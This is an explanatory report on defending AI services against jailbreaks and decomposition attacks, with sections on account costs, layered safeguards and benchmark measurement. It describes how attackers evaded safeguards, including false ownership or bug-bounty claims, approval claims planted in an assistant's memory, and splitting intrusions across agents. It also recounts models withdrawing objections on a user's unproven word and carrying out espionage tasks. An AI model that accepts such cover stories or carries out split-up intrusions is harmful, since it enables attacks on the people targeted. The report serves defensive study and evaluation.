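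Whether it is acceptable to block a quarter of matched controls depends on the danger. In one simulation, only 0.061% of honest traffic asked for any protected part, so the policy with perfect recognition would have refused about one honest request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues object that this average understates the safeguard's burden, since people who need those parts are still refused a quarter of the time. A provider might accept that rate for a short list of catastrophic dangers, but for routine programming it would drive away the service's intended users.

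### What a new account costs

The theory also assumes that the attacker can open new accounts for free. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that accounts take money and effort in practice, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks. But they may not take much of either. Google Cloud reports that attackers use automated registration, free trials and a rotating supply of accounts to get anonymous access to premium models.

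*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines why such checks often cost attackers less than providers expect. Requiring a phone number is supposed to make each account expensive, but one number can verify several accounts. At 2013 and 2014 prices, verifying 60 Google accounts separately would have cost $8.74. Sharing each SIM card among five accounts reduced that to between $2.02 and $5.38, depending on the card's price. An estimate that assumes one number per account is therefore 1.6 to 4.3 times the attacker's actual cost.

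A decomposition attack needs few accounts. In Sun and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar tasks, an attack used an average of 3.45 new accounts with no defence, and 5.42 against the most obstructive monitor with up to five attempts per part. At about 15 cents per account, both attacks cost less than a dollar. For 3.45 accounts to cost $1,000, each would have to cost nearly $300, which few honest users would pay.

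In one of Maleki and colleagues' calculations, raising the price of a single-use verification code made only honest users pay more, because attackers were buying SIM cards instead. Limiting how many accounts could share a phone number worked better. A limit of three, or of one where SIM cards were cheapest, removed the savings from sharing without raising the price for someone who needs a single account. People with good reasons to have several accounts would bear some of the burden.

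Rate limits depend on accounts too, because a service cannot stop someone's sixth attempt if each attempt seems to come from a different person. Even a perfectly enforced limit of one attempt would leave the attack success rate at 80% in the median case above. Making accounts costly to open may do more to prevent the trial and error before an attack, since the learning attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiment used 2,048 practice requests.

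Providers can sometimes link accounts using evidence other than the text of the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three AI laboratories used to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The same kinds of evidence could expose a decomposition attack, but an attacker who needs only six answers leaves far less of it than these campaigns, which made 16 million exchanges.

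### Verified identity and authorisation

Strong identity checks can move honest specialists towards the favourable case, in which they use accounts the service recognises. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, gives approved security workers models that refuse less. Individual applicants need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and they must pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government document.

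These checks exclude some honest people. The programme is unavailable in some regions, and support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. OpenAI also apologised for an error in its process that led it to remove some users' access and ask them to reapply.

Verifying who sent a request does not show whether they will share the answer. The colleague and the friend could both log in to the payroll assistant under their real names and still compare averages at lunch. Verification limits the attacker to willing accomplices and stolen or borrowed identities. It also gives investigators names if Ana's salary leaks, which may deter people with something to lose.

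Authorisation addresses the payroll case more directly, because the company can decide in advance who needs which figures. If only the budget planner and the team's manager may see the average without Ana, the assistant refuses both the colleague and the friend without having to guess whether they are working together. OpenAI does something similar in Daybreak, where it ties an organisation's approval to a named workspace or project and forbids resale or access for outsiders. However, Daybreak relaxes refusals for approved users and leaves ordinary accounts with the standard safeguards, so it would hinder a decomposition attack only if those safeguards blocked a part the attacker needed.

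A company can base such rules on job descriptions, but the operator of a public chatbot usually can't. Authorisation therefore suits narrow, specialised help better than general programming or science questions, which almost anyone may have a good reason to ask.

When the model acts through software tools, the provider can also control what leaves the system. Sun and colleagues list restricted tools, isolated workspaces and controlled release among the possible remedies, but did not test them. The payroll assistant could put the planner's average straight into a locked budget and show only the department's total. The planner's work would still get done, and the colleague would have no second average to subtract. Withholding the output is much harder when it is an explanation or a piece of code, which is useful only once the user has it.

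## Recorded misuse that mixes the kinds, and how defences are layered

Researchers usually test one kind of attack at a time so that they can measure it, but criminals and spies have no reason to keep the kinds separate. Incident reports suggest that they often combine decomposition with a much simpler tactic, falsely claiming to have permission to do the work.

### Logs from criminals' own machines

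The most direct record comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, which published its findings in August 2026. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini log the user's prompts on the user's own computer. Talos obtained a large collection of these logs after criminals exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

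One of the most common methods Talos found was claiming to own the systems involved, which the assistants often accepted without proof. Other users described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Some also split risky work across several sessions and files. Talos found no elaborate disguises, and it does not say how many people used each method.

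The rest of the session sometimes contradicted the claim. One user asked for a tool to test the defences of a home network, and the model built it. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. In another case, a model called a bulk-email project close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the user claimed that the recipients were former customers, although the names of the address lists suggested they were not. A session monitor could have caught both contradictions, though in the first case too late to withhold the tool.

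One fraudster stored a claim in the assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance, so every later session began with that claim. This jailbreak affects many sessions, but a provider could find it by checking the memory, without linking the sessions.

The Hephaestus toolkit comes closer to decomposition. It divided network break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any model had objected. But some of the agents' steps were themselves intrusions, which a provider would forbid without the network owner's consent, so the splitting hid forbidden steps as well as the overall aim. Checking the agents' actions might have stopped some of those steps, but recognising the whole campaign would have required linking their sessions.

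### An espionage campaign with a cover story

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

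Besides splitting the work, the operators had to convince Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key". In the terms used here, it was another false claim of identity. Claude's tasks included collecting passwords and copying private data, which a security firm may do only with its client's consent. The cover story made the individual tasks seem permissible, and because the work was split, no single task showed the overall plan.

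It is unclear how completely the splitting worked. Anthropic says Claude carried out the parts without the broader malicious context, but also says Claude kept its working context over several days and documented the attack from start to finish. A monitor with access to that documentation would have had much of the campaign in one place.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. Monitoring across sessions therefore caught the operation, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

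### Malware parts and false job applicants

The recorded case closest to a pure decomposition attack appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, so the developer asked for separate pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI does not consider the pieces inherently malicious, but some of them handled saved passwords or could help hide a program from antivirus software, so a stricter provider might have refused them.

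The developer used several accounts and returned to the same code in different conversations, so a monitor could have linked those conversations. In a separate Korean-language operation, each account seemed to stick to one narrow job, so a buffer for any one account would have held only part of the work. OpenAI still linked and disabled the accounts in both operations. It looks for patterns of behaviour because many individual requests fall into what it calls a "gray zone". It found no evidence that its models gave either group abilities beyond what public sources offered, so the models may have added little to what the groups could already do.

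OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT at every stage of apparently fraudulent applications for remote jobs. Their behaviour resembled known North Korean schemes. The core operators used ChatGPT to generate tailored résumés in bulk, while people who were probably contractors used it for help with application forms and interview questions.

This scheme only loosely fits the category of decomposition attack, although Brown and colleagues present it as one in their study of covert misuse. The deception comes from submitting a résumé and an interview answer under a false identity, not from combining them into a forbidden text. The operators also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in another country and how to get around its security software. A safeguard that judges single requests could have refused those. Brown and colleagues say the scheme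 achieved misuse uplift, although OpenAI could not assess whether it succeeded.

An account-level monitor would have had good evidence here, because the operators produced many invented work histories for different people. Recruitment agencies also write résumés for many people, so the fact that the histories were invented is better evidence of misuse than how many there were. OpenAI says that using AI throughout the scheme increased the operators' exposure.

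### The Las Vegas questions

In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. He shot himself just before the explosion. Police found that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. Brown and colleagues use the case as their opening example of decomposition, and quote three fairly mild questions about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. But according to the police account in Scripps News' *Investigators*, he also asked how much explosive he would need and how to buy a gun without identifying himself.

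TechSpot reported that he asked more than 17 questions over about an hour, in plain English and with no wording meant to evade safeguards. People ordinarily research a project one question at a time, and nothing published suggests that he asked for the whole plan and was refused, or that he divided it up to avoid a refusal.

The Las Vegas police released the Cybertruck suspect's questions to ChatGPT but not its answers, which OpenAI says contained public information and warnings. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect in the Cybertruck* (2025) reported about a week after the explosion that the same questions still worked and that ordinary searches could find most of the information. For their test, Brown and colleagues kept only questions that a safety-trained model refused and weak models usually got wrong. Nobody has shown that the suspect's task met either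 condition. The evidence therefore fits ordinary research by someone with a harmful aim better than it fits a decomposition attack.

The distinction matters less for defence. If he asked everything in one session, a monitor could have connected his questions about explosives with his wish to buy a gun anonymously. The sheriff knew of nothing that would have flagged the questions. Hunters, fireworks sellers and crime novelists ask many of the same questions, so a flag would justify a human review more readily than an automatic ban.

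The table applies the five sorting questions to these cases. Some answers are inferences, because the published accounts leave out most of the exchanges.

| Case | Forbidden answer when read alone? | Would requests work in a fresh conversation? | Earlier replies needed? | Where do the answers come together? | Scope that would reveal the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False ownership claims | Yes, if the claim is false | Often, if the user repeats the claim | Sometimes | Usually in the session | One session, or outside proof of ownership |
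| Hephaestus | Some, without the owner's consent | Probably | Not for most tasks | In the attackers' software | Linked sessions |
| Espionage campaign | Some, without the target's consent | Probably, with the cover story | Partly, through saved notes | In the attackers' software and Claude's notes | Linked sessions |
| Malware parts | Mostly no | Probably | Mainly for debugging | Probably outside the service | Linked sessions and accounts |
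| Job applications | Mostly no | Probably | No sign of it | In the applications | One account or several |
| Las Vegas | Unknown | Yes, in The Verge's trial | No sign of it | In the attacker's own plans | Possibly one session |

### What the reports cannot show

These cases show that attackers mix methods, but not how often. The Talos logs come from people careless enough to expose them, who may also be more likely to rely on a simple lie. Providers' reports cover only the misuse that providers detected. Short decomposition attacks from unlinked accounts are among the hardest to detect, so their absence from those reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

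Larger collections do not supply the missing rates. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, chosen because enough was known about them. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are not typical.

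The publishers also have an interest in what they report, since OpenAI and Anthropic are describing their own safeguards and Cisco sells security products. OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, while Talos says safeguards gave little protection. Both statements could be true, because they describe different samples.

Providers also cannot see what an attacker does after leaving their service. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that attackers would be running models on their own computers within a year. In the Talos logs, many attackers still used commercial assistants, but one user switched to a model without safeguards after a refusal and got the work done. The switch could be seen only in the logs on that user's side.

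### Layering the defences

A mixed campaign contains some requests that a provider can judge individually and others that it can judge only together, so it needs several safeguards and a rule for what each passes to the next. The order here applies to a model already in use. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also lists earlier measures, such as filtering the training data and testing the model before release.

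The first layer is refusal training and output checks, which apply to every exchange. They need no stored history, they can act before the user receives anything, and a mistaken refusal loses the user only one answer. They should cover the files a model writes and the actions it takes, since much of the harm in the espionage campaign came from actions. They can stop openly forbidden steps, but they will let through requests supported by a plausible lie and pieces of code that have ordinary uses.

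This layer should also pass on a record of what it refused and any permission the user claimed. In one set of 64 sessions that Talos examined, a model asked for written authorisation before attacking a website, but in other conversations it accepted a short statement that the user owned the site or server. With a record of the refusal, a later safeguard could have detected the change of story. Such a change is only a reason to look closer, because honest users also rephrase requests after a wrongful refusal.

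Many of this layer's errors affect security researchers. One user in the Talos logs appeared to be an honest bug-bounty hunter, with written rules listing the systems the client had opened to testing. The assistant helped document more than 40 findings without objecting. A check that refused every attack technique would have blocked this work, which was meant to get the flaws fixed.

The next layer is a session monitor, which compares the user's stated purpose with everything the model has done so far, including what it has stored in memory and files. It is well suited to catching cases such as a supposed home-network test that turns out to involve thousands of devices. If it is unclear whether the user has permission, the monitor can pause the work and ask for evidence, which harms an honest user less than ending the session. It should pass on a short summary of the session's purpose and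 any claims it could not verify.

Its errors affect people with long technical projects, who may lose access halfway through. The harm is greatest for defenders dealing with a live attack. Nick Biasini of Talos said in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that someone handling an incident cannot have a model refusing to help. He also found it hard to see how a provider could support legitimate researchers while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

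Account-level aggregation comes third because it requires more stored data and its mistakes can make a user lose access to the whole service. It combines the refusals, claims and session summaries from the earlier layers, and can group related requests from different accounts. Counting suspicious techniques is not enough. The espionage group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, but several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated low-risk used more. The group stood out because its software chained the techniques together and carried them out with little human help.

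An account monitor is again likely to flag honest researchers, since their ordinary work involves many requests about attacks. It may also flag customers whose API keys, the codes that let their software call the model, have been stolen. In 2026, Anthropic described attackers who used stolen keys. One campaign ran for a month entirely on such keys and mixed its traffic with that of the rightful owners, so an account monitor would attribute the attack to them. A human reviewer should therefore consider theft before closing an account, and the provider can disable the stolen key and warn its owner. The monitor will still miss campaigns spread over accounts that the provider cannot link.

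Verified access is the last defence to consider, although users need to arrange it in advance. It is for dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence, when the remaining question is whether the user has permission. Anthropic blocks requests for plainly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, but its Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue higher-risk dual-use work. The decision then relies on evidence from outside the conversation instead of the user's word, which was all that many people in the Talos logs had to offer.

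Approval should be limited to particular work where possible, because a good record does not prove good intentions. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Criminals have also tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes. The first three layers therefore need to keep running on approved accounts, with allowances for the approved work.

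This layer's errors mostly affect independent researchers and beginners, who may have no employer or contract to show. Talos describes users who received repeated requests from the models for proof of authorisation, but it could not tell whether they were novices trying to learn or people with bad intentions. A provider can let such users practise on systems built for training while it considers their applications, and let them appeal to a person if it rejects them.

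## Testing a defence against each kind of attack

Suppose a vendor offers the payroll company a safeguard and says it stops 95% of attacks. To judge that figure, the company has to know what the vendor counted as an attack and what it counted as stopping one. Both definitions should differ between jailbreaks and decomposition attacks, and a safeguard can do very well when measured against one kind while achieving nothing against the other.

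### Scoring the answer or the finished task

In a jailbreak test, a judge reads the model's answer and decides whether it is forbidden. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the attacker got a forbidden answer. The same judge would count every true decomposition attack as failed. The vendor could then truthfully report that no attack had produced a forbidden answer, even though the colleague had worked out Ana's salary.

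A test of decomposition has to score the finished task and compare the result with what the attacker could do unaided. Brown and colleagues call this difference misuse uplift in their study of covert misuse. Suppose the attacker's own model completes 30% of the tasks, which no safeguard on the assistant could prevent. With the assistant's help the attacker completes 70%, and with the vendor's safeguard switched on, 40%. The safeguard has cut the success rate by less than half, but it has cut the uplift by three-quarters, from 40 percentage points to 10.

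The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, suits a jailbreak test, which measures only whether the attacker can get a forbidden answer, but it is a poor fit for a decomposition test. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks, so an attacker with a weak open model would have little need for a stronger one.

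Testers also have to decide when an attack counts as successful. Sun and colleagues count it as successful once the attacker has received every necessary part, and they report separately whether the assembled program works. If they counted only working programs, a defence would get credit for the attacker's mistakes.

### What to hold fixed in a jailbreak test

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if both rates measure comparable things and do so accurately.

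Retries often break the first condition. In one published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a new attack collected 392 answers to each request and put forward the most promising one, while an older attack got a single answer. The new attack scored 89% and the older one 31%. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes the model's answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a slightly different judge. A tester should therefore send the plain requests as many times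 as the jailbreaks, or else successes due to repeated attempts will be credited to the jailbreak.

Some of the 160 requests were not harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A safeguard that refuses such requests will appear to stop attacks when it is really refusing honest users.

The judge causes trouble of its own. If it makes the same kinds of mistake throughout a test, then on average

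measured success = c × true success + f × (1 − true success)

where c is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, c is 0.90 and f is 0.30, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, c is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so it is 46%.

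Now suppose these are one model without and then with a defence. The defence has only changed the style of the answers in a way that affects the judge, but it seems to cut attacks by almost a quarter. This could easily happen with a defence that makes a model add warnings or hedge. A vendor should therefore have people check samples of the judge's verdicts with and without the defence.

*MT-JailBench* measured how much these choices matter for multi-turn attacks. It splits each attack into five components: the judge, the overall strategy, the writing of prompts, the rewording of failed prompts, and the rules for when to continue, retry, start again or stop. The researchers ran five published attacks on 159 goals from HarmBench under two budgets. The generous budget let each attack follow its original design, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The tight budget limited every attack to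 ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and did not let it start again after failing. They also compared the verdicts of each attack's usual judge with a stricter count that required three judges to agree.

The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o.

| Attack | Generous budget, usual judge | Tight budget, usual judge | Generous budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
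| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success came from a lenient judge, and the tight budget alone cut ActorBreaker's success rate by more than half. Crescendo's small gains under the tight budget are probably due to chance. The ranking also depends on the target. X-Teaming did best against GPT-5, with a success rate of 25.2% compared with Crescendo's 18.3%. The last column compares the attacks most fairly, but it may not give the most accurate estimate of the danger, because requiring all three judges to agree will probably exclude some real successes.

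The researchers kept the budget and judges fixed and replaced parts of Crescendo with the matching parts of other attacks. Changing how prompts were written made the most difference, while changing the rewording or the rules for continuing had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each prompt based on the conversation so far. Testing a defence only against fixed scripts therefore leaves out what may be the most effective part of these attacks.

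The researchers also combined Crescendo's prompt writing with X-Teaming's rewording and control rules. The combined attack did better than both originals on 19 of 21 models. Three existing defences, one of them designed for multi-turn conversations, had little effect on its success rate. On GPT-4o it succeeded 84.3% of the time in the main test and between 80.4% and 86.2% against the defences. On Llama 3 70B the rate fell from 88.7% to between 79.1% and 84.1%. A defence's good result against a named attack can therefore become out of date as soon as somebody combines parts of existing attacks.

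A test of a jailbreak defence should use the same goals, judge, attacking model and budget with the defence on and off. The vendor should also let the attack adapt to the defence and report how the attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts, since real attackers can continue past a tester's limit of, say, ten exchanges.

### When a flag comes too early

A monitor for decomposition has to flag the attack before the attacker has everything they need, so a test needs to record when the first flag came. Yueh-Han and colleagues accept even a flag on the first request in their test set. The Oxford benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 is stricter, and gives a monitor credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the *harm window*. This window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when it carries out the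 overall goal. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, and the researchers used it to compare 17 monitor configurations.

In the phishing example, which runs from message 0 to message 71, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14. It commits to sending it at message 25, logs in with a stolen password at message 51, and mails the stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68, which is unusually long, since the median for decomposition is ten messages. A flag at message 14 is early, and one at message 71 is too late to prevent anything.

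The table shows four ways of using one model, Gemma 4, as the monitor. The last two columns show results when the monitor may raise false alarms on at most 10% of the benign transcripts.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Attacks flagged at any time | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the latest action by itself | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its overall intention | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
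| Reads the whole conversation and judges the latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then judges those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The last three monitors have almost the same AUC, but the best of them places its first flag correctly three times as often as the worst, and still in only half of the attacks. Qwen3.6, another model, reached 54% at most. These timing figures are somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best result on the test itself. When they set thresholds on separate benign transcripts, the share of flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

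Almost all the badly timed flags were early. At the start of the phishing transcript, the user has asked only for a web search about a company's staff portal. A monitor that stops the agent there would also stop people who search for their own employer's portal, and a person reviewing the flag would find nothing to act on. The monitor may be reacting to the subject without recognising the attack, but a test that rewards any flag before the harm would still give it credit.

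Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where the harm would have begun. With most of the models they used, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. Each of these flags interrupts a conversation in which the agent was about to refuse anyway. The users in these copies were dishonest, though, so the figures measure wasted reviews more than harm to innocent people.

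Not every early flag is a mistake. Of the 21 examined closely, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was plainly unfounded. The benchmark treats drafting as harmless until the agent commits to sending the draft, but many providers would want to stop the agent at message 14, because writing a phishing email is forbidden whether or not anybody sends it.

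The monitor that judged overall intention also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which was one message too early to count. When the researchers allowed it to flag only the agent's messages, its share inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

The start of the window is a matter of judgement. A language model set it, and when a model from another company labelled 40 of the same transcripts, both marked the same message in 27. The timing score is best read as agreement with one careful definition of harm. Buyers should ask for this score alongside the ordinary detection rate, and ask to read some of the early flags.

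Success against one threat is also weak evidence of success against another. Nearly half of the benchmark's transcripts concern *prompt injection*, in which an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email, diverts it from the user's task. The monitor that judged overall intention had the highest AUC in the table, 0.96, but scored 0.52 on prompt injection, close to chance.

### How many flags are false

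Because attackers are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when its detection rate is high. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, one of which belongs to an attacker, and its monitor detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.2% of honest accounts. It will flag about 200 honest accounts and, on average, 0.9 attackers, which is about 222 honest accounts for each attacker caught.

Suppose the vendor tests the same monitor on 1,000 attackers and 1,000 honest accounts. It flags 900 attackers and two honest people, so 99.8% of its flags are right. On the real service, fewer than one flag in 200 is right. The monitor is the same, but attackers make up a far larger share of the accounts in the vendor's test. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance, because it depends partly on the share of flags that are right, which in a benchmark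 depends on how many attacks the researchers include.

Catching more attackers would hardly help the service. Even if the monitor caught every attacker, it would still flag 200 honest accounts for each one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.02% would reduce the number of honest accounts flagged per attacker caught from 222 to about 22. For half of the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 111,000.

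Whether 222 accounts is too many depends on how long each review takes and how much harm the attacker could do. At ten minutes per account, a reviewer would need 37 hours to find one attacker, which might be well worth it for biological weapons but far too long for spam.

If the 0.2% applied to requests instead of accounts, and each account sent 100 requests with independent errors, the monitor would flag about 18,000 honest people.

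The 10% limit in the Oxford benchmark is far looser than anything in this example. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack, a monitor at that limit would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each attack, even if it caught every attack. Pramod and colleagues describe 10% as the loosest limit at which most of their monitors had a usable threshold. They also tried 2% with their three main Gemma monitors on decomposition and prompt injection, and in five of the six cases no threshold met it. The benchmark is useful for comparing monitors, but it does not show that any of them is ready to block people automatically.

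### A checklist for claims about a defence

Each of these questions guards against a particular false conclusion. They matter most for monitors claimed to stop decomposition attacks, but the questions about wrongful blocks and retries apply equally to jailbreak defences.

1. **How much traffic did the monitor have access to?** The Oxford benchmark puts all the requests of an attack in one transcript. Anyone who overlooks this may conclude that a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 would also catch an attack spread over several sessions, which the benchmark did not test.

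2. **What did the test group together, and on what evidence?** A tester may give the monitor all of one attacker's requests in a single bundle. The false conclusion is that the monitor can find an attack in live traffic, when it has only recognised one that somebody else had already put together. The vendor should name the evidence that would link the requests on a real service, such as a shared account or payment method, and say how often that evidence would link strangers.

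3. **Did the test include matched controls?** Without honest requests for the same help, a monitor that recognises a sensitive subject seems to recognise attackers. A payroll monitor that blocked every question about an average with one person left out would look perfect in a test against questions about holidays and expenses. It would also refuse the budget planner every time.

4. **How many honest requests did the defence block, and which ones?** Sun and colleagues set separate limits for matched controls and unrelated traffic. A vendor that gives only one average invites the conclusion that the defence costs honest users almost nothing, when it may be refusing many of the people who need a particular kind of help.

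5. **How many times could the attacker try, and could the attacker learn from each refusal?** If the test ended at the first block, a reader may conclude that a block ends the attack. Sun and colleagues showed that even an ideal defence that works against a single attempt can lose its value once attackers may retry and learn from refusals. The vendor should report success after one, five and many attempts, with the attacker free to change the wording each time.

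6. **Could the attacker continue from a new account?** A test that stops counting once the service bans an account invites the conclusion that the ban stopped the attacker, when it may have stopped only the account. The vendor should let the attacker carry the earlier answers over to a fresh account, and should report how many accounts the attacker needed to finish the task and what they cost.
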